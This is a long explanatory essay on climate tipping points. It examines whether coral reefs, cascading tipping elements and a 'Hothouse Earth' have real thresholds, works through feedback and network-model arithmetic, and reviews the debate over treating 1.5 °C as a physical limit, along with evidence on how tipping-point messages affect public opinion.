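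A much larger study followed in June 2026. Joseph Maina of Macquarie University and colleagues trained a model on more than 45,000 reef observations and 42 environmental and human factors, then used it to project how reefs would fare to 2050 under high emissions, according to Mongabay's *Not all coral reefs are doomed as a result of climate change* (2026). Inside Climate News' *More Coral Reefs May Survive Climate Change Than Scientists Once Thought* appears to cover the same study, and reports that it identified more than 64,000 square miles of reef (about 166,000 km²) with the potential to endure. Models trained on past conditions are less reliable for heat that few reefs have yet experienced.

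Direct measurements confirm that reefs differ in how much heat they tolerate. In heat tests on the Great Barrier Reef, the temperature at which corals lost half their photosynthetic efficiency varied by 1.8 °C between reefs (*Thermal tolerance traits of individual corals are widely distributed*). In the western Atlantic, *Coral cover and species responses to heat exposure vary* reports that each degree heating week removed 2.4% of the living coral in the Dry Tortugas, off Florida, but only 0.7% in the US Virgin Islands. At those rates, 8 degree heating weeks would remove about 19% of the coral in the Dry Tortugas and 6% in the Virgin Islands. Some corals in the northern Red Sea do not bleach even at 5 to 7 °C above their normal summer maximum (*The Arabian Seas*).

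Cool water rising from below makes some reefs in the Andaman Sea refuges from heat, but *Tropical climate modes control strength and distribution of thermal stress mitigation* concludes that this protection weakens in some years.

Christopher Cornwall, who co-wrote the 1.2 °C paper, also thinks some reefs may avoid permanent loss. He and Timmerman argue in *The Future Remains Bleak For Corals* that this could happen if corals become more tolerant of heat, or if people cut emissions and carry out large-scale reef restoration with heat-tolerant corals.

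"We're not saying everything is now lost," McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025) wrote in *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*, released the same day as the report. They expect different reefs to respond at different times and to different degrees. They also explained why the announcement came in 2025, although warming had passed 1.2 °C before the 2023 report. Between the two reports, warming exceeded 1.5 °C for a single year in 2024, bleaching broke records, and they became more certain that long-term warming would reach 1.5 °C within a decade. The announcement reflected this stronger evidence, rather than reefs crossing a particular line in 2025.

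Melanie McField, speaking to Gizmodo, compared reefs to 100 people who all have a cholesterol level of 300 and are all in danger, but will die at different rates. This is a fair answer to the charge that the report treats all reefs alike. However, it is an odd defence of a tipping point, because the risk from cholesterol rises gradually and doctors choose the cut-off for "high".

Michael Studivan, a coral ecologist at the University of Miami who agrees with the announcement, gives a better reason in Scientific American's *Coral Die-Off Marks Earth's First Climate 'Tipping Point,' Scientists Say*. Reefs used to recover between disturbances, and he thinks this has more or less stopped. If a reef needs ten years to regrow and severe heat returns every six, it will have less coral after each cycle. That could create a real threshold for an individual reef, crossed when heatwaves start to return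 faster than its coral can regrow.

### How sudden losses can add up to a gradual decline

Once heat has killed the coral on a reef, seaweed can take over and keep young corals from settling, so the reef may not return when the water cools. But the death of a reef in the Caribbean has almost no effect on one off Indonesia. The 2022 assessment listed reefs as a regional tipping element because the feedbacks are local but can act at the same time across large areas. As with the thawing Arctic hillsides, global coral loss would jump only if many of the local thresholds lay close together.

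Suppose there are 1,000 reefs, and each one loses all its coral, permanently, at its own level of global warming. The thresholds follow a bell curve centred on 1.5 °C with standard deviation s. The share of reefs lost at warming W is then

Φ((W − 1.5)/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares a narrow spread with a wide one. Both are invented.

| Global warming | Reefs lost if s = 0.1 °C | Reefs lost if s = 0.5 °C |
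|---|---|---|
| 1.2 °C | 1 | 274 |
| 1.4 °C | 159 | 421 |
| 1.6 °C | 841 | 579 |
| 1.8 °C | 999 | 726 |
| 2.0 °C | 1,000 | 841 |

With the narrow spread, 682 reefs die between 1.4 and 1.6 °C. At roughly the recent pace of a quarter of a degree per decade, that warming takes eight years, and most people would call the result a global collapse. With the wide spread, the same warming kills 158 reefs, and the total never jumps even though every reef tips abruptly. Individual reefs can therefore have tipping points without there being a global one.

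A gradual decline can still be irreversible. In the wide case, if warming peaks at 2.0 °C and then falls to 1.5 °C, 841 reefs stay dead, compared with 500 if warming stops at 1.5 °C. Pearce-Kelly and colleagues cite a similar projection, in which corals fared little better when warming peaked at 2 °C and fell to 1.5 °C than when it stayed at 2 °C.

Nobody knows how widely warming thresholds vary among reefs. The projections that Pearce-Kelly and colleagues cite imply a fairly narrow range, with 70 to 90% of coral lost at 1.5 °C of global warming and 99% at 2 °C. But excess-heat models usually apply the same heat limit to every reef, which probably makes the thresholds cluster more than they do in nature. Measured differences in heat tolerance suggest a wider range, though they don't translate directly into degrees of global warming, because corals in warmer water tend to be hardier. On the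 Great Barrier Reef, heat tolerance generally declined towards the cooler south, yet southern corals held up better when researchers heated them to 9 °C above their local conditions.

So far, coral loss in the Pacific looks more gradual and uneven than abrupt. Reefs there lost nearly a fifth of their living coral over four decades, with declines in the north and stable or growing cover in the south, according to Science Media Centre's *Global and local action needed to protect Pacific coral reefs*. But the hottest years came at the end of that period, and a marine heatwave can hit many reefs at once, so losses may still come suddenly.

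### A search for thresholds in 4,601 results

Ecologists have the same argument about many other ecosystems. *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues, 2020) pooled 4,601 results from field experiments and observations. The results came from 24 published meta-analyses, which the team divided into 36 datasets (the abstract calls these 36 meta-analyses). Each dataset covered one kind of response to one pressure, such as warming, fertiliser or land-use change. Each result paired the strength of the pressure with the size of the response, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between disturbed and undisturbed conditions.

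The team applied three tests to every dataset:

1. Does the response change with the pressure at all? It did in 23 of the 36.
2. Does the spread of responses change? Around a threshold, some ecosystems have tipped and others haven't, so the results should scatter more widely. The spread changed significantly in eight datasets.
3. Do the responses fall into separate groups, as they would if ecosystems had two alternative states? They did in none.

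In three of the eight datasets where the spread changed, it widened only at the most extreme pressure, and in two it narrowed. The other three were consistent with a threshold, including the one on how warming affects corals. This exception is relevant when the study is cited against the coral claim, but it is weak evidence of a threshold because 36 tests at the usual 5% significance level would produce about two positive results by chance. More often, responses grew gradually and varied widely. Even under the weakest pressures, some ecosystems changed more than fivefold.

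This method can miss thresholds that exist. Lade, Wang-Erlandsson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Empirical pressure-response relations can benefit assessment of safe operating spaces* that pooling cases with different thresholds hides them, as in the wide column of the table. They also cite extensive evidence of thresholds in particular ecosystems. Hillebrand and colleagues had already demonstrated the problem using artificial data with known thresholds. Their tests found the thresholds in clean data, but moderate noise made the third test useless, and the second weakened quickly unless every ecosystem had the same threshold. Hillebrand writes in *On using thresholds in addressing environmental change* that reviewers had objected that a lack of evidence for thresholds is not evidence of their absence, which led the team to interpret its results more carefully.

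The study therefore supports a claim about detecting thresholds, but provides little evidence about how common they are. Hillebrand and colleagues think the difficulty of detection alone makes thresholds a poor basis for policy, since a manager cannot stay below a limit that nobody can locate. They also worry that people who expect thresholds will underestimate the damage from small pressures, and will think scientists exaggerated when no sudden change arrives. Lade and colleagues answer that people can act more cautiously if they know a threshold exists, even when its position is uncertain. They cite behavioural experiments in which people sharing a resource harvested less to avoid crossing a threshold.

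The Stockholm Resilience Centre was a partner in the 2025 report, but its *Protecting coral reefs with hopeful visions* (2026) acknowledges that announcing a crossed threshold may lead people, governments and funders to believe it is too late to save reefs. McField and colleagues want more money for conservation and faster emission cuts. In the table's wide case, stopping warming at 1.6 °C instead of 1.8 °C saves 147 of the 1,000 reefs, although both temperatures are above the central threshold.

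## Cascades and the "Hothouse Earth" hypothesis

Some tipping elements affect each other. Meltwater from Greenland, for example, makes the ocean less salty where the AMOC's water sinks. In *Trajectories of the Earth System in the Anthropocene*, Steffen, Rockström and colleagues (2018) proposed that such connections might carry the whole planet past a threshold, perhaps at about 2 °C of warming. Beyond it, the Earth would keep warming by itself even if people cut their emissions. Steffen and colleagues called this path "Hothouse Earth".

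The article made front pages. Angus (2018) quotes a Sky News headline, "Earth is 1°C away from hothouse state that threatens the future of humanity." The world had already warmed by about 1 °C, so the arithmetic was right, but the headline treated a possible threshold as a known one.

### What the hypothesis claims

For the past 1.2 million years, the climate has swung between ice ages and warmer periods in a cycle of roughly 100,000 years. Steffen and colleagues suggest that people have already pushed the planet out of that cycle and that it could now follow one of two paths. On the "Stabilized Earth" path, warming stays at or below 2 °C. They think the climate would stay there only if people kept it there by cutting emissions, protecting forests and perhaps removing carbon dioxide from the air. On the "Hothouse Earth" path, feedbacks drive further warming and produce conditions that the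 Earth last had several million years ago.

In the proposed chain, elements with low thresholds, such as the Greenland ice sheet, tip first. Together with more gradual feedbacks, they raise the global temperature enough to tip elements with higher thresholds, which raise it further. Some links don't depend on a rise in global temperature. For instance, losing Greenland's ice could disrupt the AMOC, causing heat to build up in the Southern Ocean. That heat, along with higher seas, could speed up ice loss from East Antarctica over several centuries.

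Steffen and colleagues based this chain on earlier studies and expert judgement and did not simulate it. They said the threshold's position was uncertain and chose 2 °C by "taking a risk-averse approach", because that much warming might start a cascade. Their closing questions for further research include whether humanity is at risk of crossing such a threshold at all. They were less careful in a diagram caption, which describes the path beyond 2 °C as "essentially irreversible" without a "might" or "could".

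### Influence, triggering and runaway

Discussions of cascades often merge three claims:

1. Tipping elements influence one another.
2. The tipping of one element can tip another.
3. Global warming as a whole can become self-perpetuating, so that it continues after people stop causing it.

There is good evidence that tipping elements influence one another, but the collapse of one does not always make another more likely to collapse. If the AMOC collapsed, less heat would reach Greenland, which would help its ice sheet survive.

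There is less evidence that one element can tip another. Steffen and colleagues point to the ice ages, when changes in the AMOC let heat build up in the south. That heat may later have helped to destabilise ice sheets in the north. But according to the 2025 Global Tipping Points report, the 2023 edition found little empirical evidence of tipping cascades. *Exploring the risks of cascading tipping points in a warming world*, a Carbon Brief guest post by researchers who reviewed the subject, describes the ways elements might trigger each other as largely underexplored.

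Whether warming can sustain itself depends on how much further warming each degree causes, so a confirmed cascade would not be enough to establish the third claim. If Greenland's meltwater shut down the AMOC, for example, two elements would have tipped, with severe consequences, but neither change would necessarily release much greenhouse gas.

### The feedback arithmetic

We can apply the loop gain from the first section to the whole planet. If each degree of warming causes a further f degrees, an initial warming of ΔT₀ grows round by round to

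ΔT = ΔT₀ / (1 − f)

as long as f is less than 1. With an initial warming of 2 °C, an f of 0.5 gives a total of 4 °C and an f of 0.8 gives 10 °C. If f reaches 1, the warming runs away. The initial warming already includes fast feedbacks such as extra water vapour in the air, so f measures only what comes on top.

Steffen and colleagues provide the figures for an estimate. They list the extra warming that five carbon feedbacks would cause by 2100 if the world warmed by about 2 °C:

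| Feedback | Extra warming by 2100, °C |
|---|---|
| Weaker uptake of carbon by land and ocean | 0.25 (0.13 to 0.37) |
| Thawing permafrost | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.16) |
| Dieback of northern (boreal) forests | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.10) |
| Dieback of the Amazon rainforest | 0.05 (0.03 to 0.11) |
| More respiration by ocean bacteria | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.47 (0.24 to 0.66) |

Dividing 0.47 by 2 gives an f of about 0.24, with a range of 0.12 to 0.33. An initial warming of 2 °C would then grow to 2.6 °C, or to 3.0 °C at the top of the range, and stop there, which is a substantial addition but far from a runaway. If the 0.47 °C already includes the later rounds, f is only 0.19 and the total is 2.47 °C.

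More than half of the total comes from weaker carbon uptake by land and ocean, a feedback for which Steffen and colleagues see no apparent threshold. Permafrost and the two forests together add 0.20 °C, so their share of f is about 0.10.

The table stops at 2100. After that, permafrost would keep thawing, methane hydrates under the sea could break down, and shrinking ice sheets would expose darker ground and water. Steffen and colleagues stress that some feedbacks that look negligible this century could become significant over centuries or millennia. The long-run f is therefore probably higher than 0.24, although the ocean would also keep absorbing carbon dioxide. To bring f to 1, the missing feedbacks would have to be more than three times as strong as everything in the table combined, or about twice as strong if the table's upper figures are right. Nobody has shown that they are that strong,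 but the table doesn't rule it out.

A single value of f also can't show a threshold, because it spreads the extra warming evenly over every degree. Suppose permafrost and the forests caused all 0.20 °C of their extra warming while the planet warmed from 2.0 to 2.1 °C. Over that tenth of a degree, f would be 2 and the warming would sustain itself. But the feedback would end once those stores had lost their carbon, and the planet would settle a few tenths of a degree warmer. A global tipping point can therefore exist without leading to a hothouse. To get from 2 °C to 4 °C with no further human contribution, the feedbacks would have to supply the whole 2 °C, and the elements would need thresholds close enough together for each element to warm the planet to the next threshold.

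### A model of four dominoes

The best-known test of whether one element can tip another is a network model by Wunderling, Donges and colleagues (2021), in *Interacting tipping elements increase risk of climate domino effects under global warming*. Its four elements are the Greenland ice sheet, the West Antarctic ice sheet, the AMOC and the Amazon rainforest. Each follows the fold equation from the first section, with an extra term for the push it gets from the others:

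τᵢ dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ − xᵢ³ + 0.385 (T/Tᵢ) + (d/10) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ (xⱼ + 1)

Here xᵢ is about −1 before an element tips and about 1 afterwards, T is global warming, Tᵢ is the element's own threshold, and τᵢ sets how fast it changes. The value 0.385 is the forcing at the fold, so an element without links tips when T reaches Tᵢ. Each sᵢⱼ is the strength of the link from element j to element i, and d scales all these strengths together. An element j that has not tipped has almost no effect on the others, because xⱼ + 1 is then close to zero.

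The link strengths come from a 2009 survey in which Elmar Kriegler and colleagues asked experts how much the tipping of one element would change the probability that another tips. The experts thought that losing the Greenland ice sheet could make an AMOC collapse up to ten times as likely, and that an AMOC collapse could make losing the ice sheet as little as a tenth as likely. Wunderling and colleagues converted these factors into link strengths, drawing the effect of Greenland on the AMOC at random between 1 and 10 and the reverse effect between −1 and −10. Of the seven links, four destabilise, one stabilises and two could do either. The survey doesn't determine d, so the researchers tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02.

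The researchers simulated about 3.7 million combinations of warming, thresholds and links between elements. At least one element tipped by 2 °C of warming in 61% of cases. In 39%, two or more tipped within the same tenth of a degree, which the researchers counted as a cascade. Greenland started up to 65% of cascades, West Antarctica 23% and the AMOC 13%. The AMOC more often passed a cascade on than started one, and the Amazon appeared only at the end of cascades.

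### Which results come from the assumptions

The 61% follows almost entirely from the thresholds that Wunderling and colleagues assumed. They drew Greenland's threshold uniformly from 0.8 to 3.2 °C, which puts half of the draws below 2 °C, and West Antarctica's from 0.8 to 5.5 °C, which puts about 26% below 2 °C. The chance that at least one of the two thresholds is below 2 °C is 1 − 0.5 × 0.74, or 63%, even without any links between elements. The AMOC and the Amazon, with thresholds of at least 3.5 °C, cannot tip by 2 °C unless another element pushes them.

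The share of cascades depends on how strong the links are allowed to be:

| Highest d allowed | One element tips alone by 2 °C | Two or more tip together by 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 56% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 42% | 19% |
| 0.50 | 31% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 26% | 34% |
| 1.00 | 22% | 39% |

The 39% gives equal weight to every value of d up to 1, and the higher values represent very strong interactions. When Greenland tips, the push on the AMOC rises by about d × s/5. For a link in the middle of the range (s = 5.5), this exceeds 0.385 once d is above 0.35. So for about two-thirds of the values of d tested, losing Greenland's ice sheet is enough to tip the AMOC even if warming has no effect on it.

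The model's set-up also largely determines the role each element plays. Ice sheets start most cascades because they have the lowest thresholds, and because Wunderling and colleagues counted the element whose threshold was closest to the current temperature as the one that started the cascade. The AMOC passes cascades on because it has the most links. The Amazon comes last because the model gives it no influence on the other elements. The researchers explain most of this, and call the model a "hypotheses generator" that is not meant to predict.

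The model's treatment of time is a bigger difficulty. The researchers held each level of warming constant for the equivalent of about 100,000 years, and they describe the cascades as long-term commitments rather than forecasts. They also made each element's push on another depend on how far the first has tipped, whereas the AMOC responds to how fast meltwater arrives. Greenland holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 7 metres. If that ice melted over 4,900 years, the model's reference time, it would supply less than 0.02 Sv of fresh water on average, and none once it had gone, but the model keeps the push at full strength permanently. Faster melting would supply fresh water at a higher rate, but for a shorter time.

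The model also cannot produce a hothouse, because Wunderling and colleagues set the global temperature as an input. An element that tips affects the elements linked to it but does not warm the planet. The 39% figure is sometimes useful as a warning about linked ice sheets and ocean currents, but it is not evidence about whether warming can sustain itself.

In *A risk assessment framework for interacting tipping elements*, Bara, Wunderling and Barfuss describe a newer network of nine parts of the climate system, in which links act directly on probabilities. One referee objected that many of its conclusions seemed to follow from the assumptions, since a network in which most links are destabilising will be less stable. The authors agreed that this overall result was not a discovery, but replied that the model also shows something less obvious, that the few strong stabilising links cannot offset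 the rest. They also accepted that a single missing link could change the results greatly. Researchers do not know whether some of the known links, such as the effect of El Niño on the AMOC, are stabilising.

### Is there evidence of a cliff?

The IPCC's *Technical Summary* reports no evidence of abrupt change in projections of global temperature for the next century. Warming from carbon dioxide rises almost in a straight line with total emissions, up to at least 2 °C. A constant f below 1 is compatible with this because it only makes the line steeper, whereas a planetary threshold would eventually bend it. The IPCC also has high confidence that human emissions will affect the amount of carbon dioxide in the air in 2100 more than carbon feedbacks will.

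These findings and the hothouse hypothesis mostly concern different temperatures and periods. The linear relationship between total emissions and warming covers this century and is well supported only up to about 2 °C, while Steffen and colleagues consider what happens above 2 °C, much of it later. The IPCC has low confidence that total emissions alone will still predict temperature after 2100 if emissions are very low or negative, because feedbacks are uncertain. It also has high confidence that regional tipping points cannot be excluded. As Wunderling and colleagues point out, the most advanced climate models cannot yet simulate many of the interactions between tipping elements, so a smooth projection is weaker evidence than one from a complete model would be.

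Seaver Wang of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group in California, led a review of ten proposed tipping elements, *Mechanisms And Impacts Of Earth System Tipping Elements* (2023). Wang and colleagues concluded that most of them could not change abruptly within years, and that some may not tip at all. They also put the feedbacks into a simple climate model and found they added about 0.21 °C by 2100 (range 0.10 to 0.36) under very high emissions. That scenario warms the world by more than 4 °C, so the feedbacks add about 0.05 °C per degree of warming, half of what permafrost and the forests contribute in the 2018 table. In Eos' *What We Know and Don't Know About Climate Tipping Elements*, Wang calls cascades concerning but very uncertain, and expects them to take a couple of centuries or more.

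Wang went further in *There Is No Climate Tipping Point* (2023), an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, arguing that climate impacts will worsen gradually rather than abruptly. In one sentence, Wang claims only that the literature has not identified an approaching global tipping point for the scenarios now considered likely. Elsewhere, Wang claims that no such point exists, as the title does, and that people will always have the main control over the climate. The evidence supports the more careful claim, because failing to find a threshold with incomplete models, over a single century, does not show that there isn't one.

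Steffen and colleagues note that in the distant past the Earth was much hotter at carbon dioxide levels that people have already reached or could reach this century. This is a good reason to expect more warming in the long run than by 2100, but it is not evidence of a runaway, because a planet can settle at a high temperature under a steady, high level of carbon dioxide with f well below 1.

### The case for precaution

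Ripple, Wolf and colleagues restate the hypothesis in *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory* (2026), writing that crossing uncertain thresholds "could commit the planet to a hothouse trajectory". Their co-authors include Nico Wunderling and, from the 2018 team, Johan Rockström, Katherine Richardson and Hans Joachim Schellnhuber. They base their case on precaution, as the 2018 article did.

Another recent study shows how much such claims depend on a model. Nyström and Bertolami (2025) modelled a runaway shift from the Holocene, the mild period of the past 11,700 years, to a hothouse. According to their *Authors’ response to minor revision*, the referee was satisfied that they had made it clearer that the scenario was hypothetical, but still asked them to add "in this model" in one place. The referee also doubted that the Amazon was showing signs of large-scale tipping. Parts of the forest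 now release more carbon than they absorb, but the forest as a whole has not begun a self-sustaining dieback. Nyström and Bertolami reworded their claim to say that the Amazon may be approaching a threshold.

In June 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board published a brief on tipping points. According to United Nations University's *Earth System Tipping Points*, the brief acknowledges that certainty varies about which systems are close to a threshold, states that the probability of tipping rises significantly with warming, and warns of destabilising interactions. The brief adds official weight to the cascade research but is not an independent check on it, because the board produced it with the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), where Wunderling and colleagues built their network. PIK's *New UN brief highlights governance challenge of Earth system tipping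 points* (2026) announced the partnership.

Ricarda Winkelmann, who worked on both the 2018 article and the network model, gives the most direct defence. In PIK's *Tipping elements can destabilize each other, leading to climate domino effects*, she calls it "a daring bet" to hope that the uncertainties will turn out well, given what is at stake. The network leaves out several elements and links, including some that Wunderling and colleagues know would make it less stable. Unknown links could also be stabilising, but an unknown cascade that made the planet uninhabitable for many people would do far more harm than a stabilising link would do good, and nobody can test beforehand which exists.

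This is a strong argument for cutting emissions quickly, and Wang agrees that cuts reduce the risk from tipping elements and their interactions. But it gives little support to any particular threshold, because a more cautious person could use the same reasoning to choose 1.5 or 1.8 °C. Wang also worries that belief in an imminent cliff makes people fatalistic and draws attention away from technologies that need decades to develop.

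Whether a planetary threshold exists would matter most in practice if the world passed 2 °C. Steffen and colleagues think that, beyond such a threshold, returning to a stable climate would be very difficult whatever people did. If f is about 0.24 and there is no threshold, avoiding 0.1 °C of direct warming prevents about 0.13 °C in total, both above and below 2 °C. Someone who takes the 2 °C figure as established might give up on emission cuts when feedbacks make them more valuable.

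## The 1.5 °C limit mistaken for a physical threshold

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to hold long-term warming well under 2 °C and to aim for no more than 1.5 °C. Both figures are policy benchmarks that people chose. A physical threshold depends on the ice sheet, ocean or forest itself, and negotiation can't change it. Many people now speak of 1.5 °C as if it were a temperature at which the climate suddenly and drastically worsens. Kopp and colleagues cite interviews and surveys by the political scientist Manjana Milkoreit suggesting that this confusion was common even among participants in the 2017 international climate negotiations.

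Elisabeth Gilmore, an environmental engineer who co-wrote the critique with Kopp, said in a Rutgers University announcement that "1.45°C is bad, and 1.55°C is worse". Someone who believes 1.5 °C is a physical threshold may instead think that 1.4 °C is safe and 1.6 °C is hopeless.

### How a target came to sound like a cliff

Temperature limits began as rules of thumb. The economist William Nordhaus, often credited with the 2 °C figure, used it that way in early cost-benefit analyses. Kopp and colleagues write that the Paris limits rested largely on evidence of economic harm and concern for vulnerable places. Fear of sudden change probably contributed, but nobody derived 1.5 °C from the melting of a particular ice sheet.

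Climate scientists then linked temperature targets more closely to physical thresholds. In 2007 Timothy Lenton and Hans Joachim Schellnhuber argued that governments could rule out any strategy that clearly failed to avert the risk of reaching a tipping point. The 2008 paper that defined tipping elements gave "increasing political demand to define and justify binding temperature targets" as one reason for reviewing them.

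In a 2019 *Nature* commentary, reposted by Transcend as *Climate Tipping Points*, Lenton and colleagues argued that if tipping points were looking more likely, warming had to stay within 1.5 °C. This argument supports 1.5 °C as a benchmark, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the thresholds lie there. Climate campaigners also justified urgent action by warning that the world was approaching a threshold of irreversible change. According to Grist, Kopp and colleagues found many references to "the 1.5-degree C tipping point" in the news and in scientific studies.

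### What the 2022 assessment found at 1.5 °C

The title of the 2022 assessment by Armstrong McKay and colleagues, *Exceeding 1.5 °C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, made it easier to mistake 1.5 °C for a physical threshold. Kopp and colleagues call the title provocative and say it doesn't match the findings. Armstrong McKay and colleagues identified nothing physically special about 1.5 °C. They concluded that the world may already have crossed five thresholds, and that further warming would keep raising the likelihood of crossing these and others.

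The title does have some basis. Greenland, West Antarctica and land permafrost all have a central estimate of exactly 1.5 °C, but each of those estimates sits inside a wide range. Greenland's runs from 0.8 to 3.0 °C. If we treat the ends as the 5% and 95% points, as Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox did, and fit a skewed bell curve, the chance that warming has passed Greenland's threshold is roughly:

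| Global warming | Chance of having passed Greenland's threshold |
|---|---|
| 1.3 °C | 36% |
| 1.4 °C | 43% |
| 1.5 °C | 50% |
| 1.6 °C | 56% |
| 1.7 °C | 62% |

Greenland may well have a sharp threshold, but nobody knows where it is, so the risk of crossing it rises smoothly with warming. Each tenth of a degree adds 6 or 7 percentage points to that risk, on either side of 1.5 °C.

Kopp and colleagues imagine that scientists knew sustained warming above exactly 1.50 °C would doom the ice sheets and reefs. It might then be worth going to great lengths to stop at 1.49 °C, perhaps even spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. With the odds in the table, however, that last hundredth of a degree changes the chance of dooming Greenland's ice sheet by about two-thirds of a percentage point. That last hundredth is still worth avoiding, but is a poor reason for an emergency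 measure with risks of its own.

### The case against the phrase

Kopp and colleagues think the problem extends beyond the 1.5 °C limit. More than 2,200 papers now use the idea of tipping points, and they apply it to food waste, clean energy prices and social cohesion as well as to the AMOC. Kopp and colleagues doubt that anyone can learn much from such a broad concept. They point out that even the original example, the "tipping" of segregated neighbourhoods, is in dispute because later data did not fit it well. People can also use the phrase for almost any cause. In December 2023 the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, warned that pressure against fossil fuels "may reach a tipping point with irreversible consequences".

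They also object that urgency alone doesn't make people act. Social psychologists find that people prepare best for threats that seem fairly certain and close in time and place, whereas climate tipping points seem uncertain and remote. Political scientists find that democracies often change policy after a "focusing event", a visible crisis that opens the way for remedies specialists have already worked out. New York City, for example, spent heavily on climate adaptation after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. But a tipping point is hard to recognise even while it is happening. Kopp told Grist that nobody will announce that today is the day West Antarctica is collapsing.

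A threshold that can only be estimated within a wide range is also a poor basis for a target. Kopp and colleagues propose that for talk of a tipping point to be useful in government, someone should be able to say what they would do if, and only if, they knew the threshold was near. (AI companies attempt something similar when they tie safeguards to danger levels.) Coastal planners in some places already allow for very high sea levels, and they don't need a tipping-point policy to do so. For most other tipping elements, the only proposals beyond faster emission cuts are forms of geoengineering.

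This test is a little too strict, because knowing that a threshold might exist can affect how fast a country cuts emissions, even if no separate measure is needed. The test is still useful for identifying plans that depend on a warning nobody can give.

Kopp and colleagues propose several changes of wording:

- Researchers should state separately whether a change is abrupt, irreversible or self-amplifying.
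- Outcomes whose probability nobody knows could be called "potential surprises", a phrase that a United States climate assessment has already used.
- People who study helpful social changes, such as a rapid switch to electric cars, could talk of "leverage points".
- Everyone should call 1.5 °C a policy benchmark, which limits cumulative harm.

The first and last of these would remove most of the confusion with few drawbacks. "Potential surprises" is less convincing because scientists have discussed the loss of West Antarctica's ice for decades, and the phrase doesn't convey that the loss would be permanent.

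### What the defenders accept

Lenton conceded very little, telling Grist that tipping points are real and well established, that the critique could give readers the false impression that they don't exist, and that it misrepresented efforts to clarify the term. In his experience, the phrase helps people understand the risks. His worry about readers was reasonable. Scientific American's *Why 'Tipping Points' Are the Wrong Way to Talk about Climate Change* reports that the critics still think the concept can be useful in public messages if scientists are clearer about definitions and uncertainty, but someone who read only the headline would not know that.

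Steven Smith, Milkoreit, Frank Geels and Lenton responded in *Nature Climate Change* in 2025 with *Advancing science, policy and action in tipping points research*. Börner and Dijkstra cite that paper when they call for new definitions in time for the next IPCC assessment. The two camps overlap. The critics rely on Milkoreit's survey of negotiators, and she has published her own warning about the overuse of social tipping points.

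Stocker, Jones and colleagues (2024) accept more of the critique in *Reflecting on the Science of Climate Tipping Points*, an earlier response to a draft that appeared in 2023. They agree that the public, policymakers and scientists increasingly see tipping points differently, and that news media regularly turn the research into "doomsday" scenarios. But they consider the underlying concern fully justified. They propose a formal assessment by the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, within about a decade.

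They compare this with the carbon budget, the idea that a given amount of warming allows a given total of emissions. It entered the scientific literature in about 2009, and by 2013 the consensus was firm enough to survive strong resistance from some policymakers. That is an encouraging precedent for reaching agreement, but scientists had a simple relationship to agree on, because warming rises almost in a straight line with total emissions. An assessment of tipping points might mostly establish that the ranges are wide. That would still help, because a government could then cite an agreed range instead of picking the most alarming or most comforting paper.

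Abrams and colleagues, who include both Milkoreit and Lenton, make the largest concessions. They accept that researchers use the term "tipping point" inconsistently and too broadly, and they agree with critics that single thresholds are too simple. They would not apply the term to gradual global warming, which lacks the required kind of self-reinforcing feedback, or to the spread of smartphones, which had no sharp threshold. For systems that do qualify, they would rate the strength of the feedback, threshold and persistence instead of arguing over whether the system counts.

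They argue that uncertain thresholds can still be useful for policy, because people act on imprecise information all the time and a threshold that moves as other conditions change is a reason to act earlier. This is a fair argument for precaution, but it cannot justify any particular number. Their own paper still includes a table of examples that gives the AMOC a threshold of "~4 °C", with no range and no mention of the other conditions it depends on.

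### Do the messages change minds?

Lenton expects the idea of tipping points to help people grasp the danger, while Kopp and colleagues suspect that it encourages fear and "doomism", the belief that it is too late to act. Experiments so far give little support to either prediction.

In a preregistered online experiment from 2020, which Kopp and colleagues cite, researchers randomly assigned 398 people to four groups. One group read that continued emissions would change the climate steadily and watched a straight line climb across a graph. A second read that the climate would change abruptly once it reached tipping points and watched a curve that grew steeper. A third read only basic facts about climate change, and the fourth read nothing.

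People who had read about tipping points thought abrupt changes were more likely, so they had understood the message. But they did not see climate change as riskier, more catastrophic or less controllable than people who had read about steady change did, and they felt no less able to do something about it. Both groups were willing to donate more to an environmental organisation than the group that had read nothing. Reading about climate change seems to have mattered more than whether the change was described as abrupt or steady.

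With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences between two groups of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a small effect. In a larger Norwegian experiment, reported in *Missing the (tipping) point*, Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues (2024) gave 424 people a text about tipping points and 427 people a text about climate change in general. The tipping-point text raised concern somewhat more, but the effects were very small overall. Only 13% of the participants knew an example or a characteristic of a climate tipping point, so the concept is unlikely to have done much to motivate or discourage the Norwegian public.

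Rob Bellamy's 2023 survey of the British public gives Kopp and colleagues somewhat better support. People knew less about tipping points than about climate change in general, and were more doubtful that society could respond to them effectively. But the survey cannot show that hearing about tipping points caused the doubt. People may reasonably have judged that a collapsing ice sheet is harder to deal with than a hotter summer.

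More intense experiences may have more effect. An early study found that people were more concerned about climate change, and more willing to act, after watching *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 disaster film about sudden cooling, though follow-up studies had inconsistent results. Van Beek, Milkoreit and colleagues, in *The effects of serious gaming on risk perceptions of climate tipping points*, tested a role-playing game on scientists and campaigners involved in climate negotiations. According to Nadeau and colleagues, the measurements showed no significant change, possibly because the players were already very concerned, although their comments suggested that some became more concerned.

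### Games with known and unknown thresholds

A sharp threshold clearly helps people cooperate in one setting. In laboratory games published in 2012 and 2014, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg gave groups of ten players money that they could keep or contribute to a common effort. If a group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost a large sum. Players could first make nonbinding proposals and pledges.

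Most groups that knew the exact threshold reached it. Groups that knew only a wide range for the threshold contributed far too little and almost always suffered the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. In the later games, cooperation returned once the range was narrow enough.

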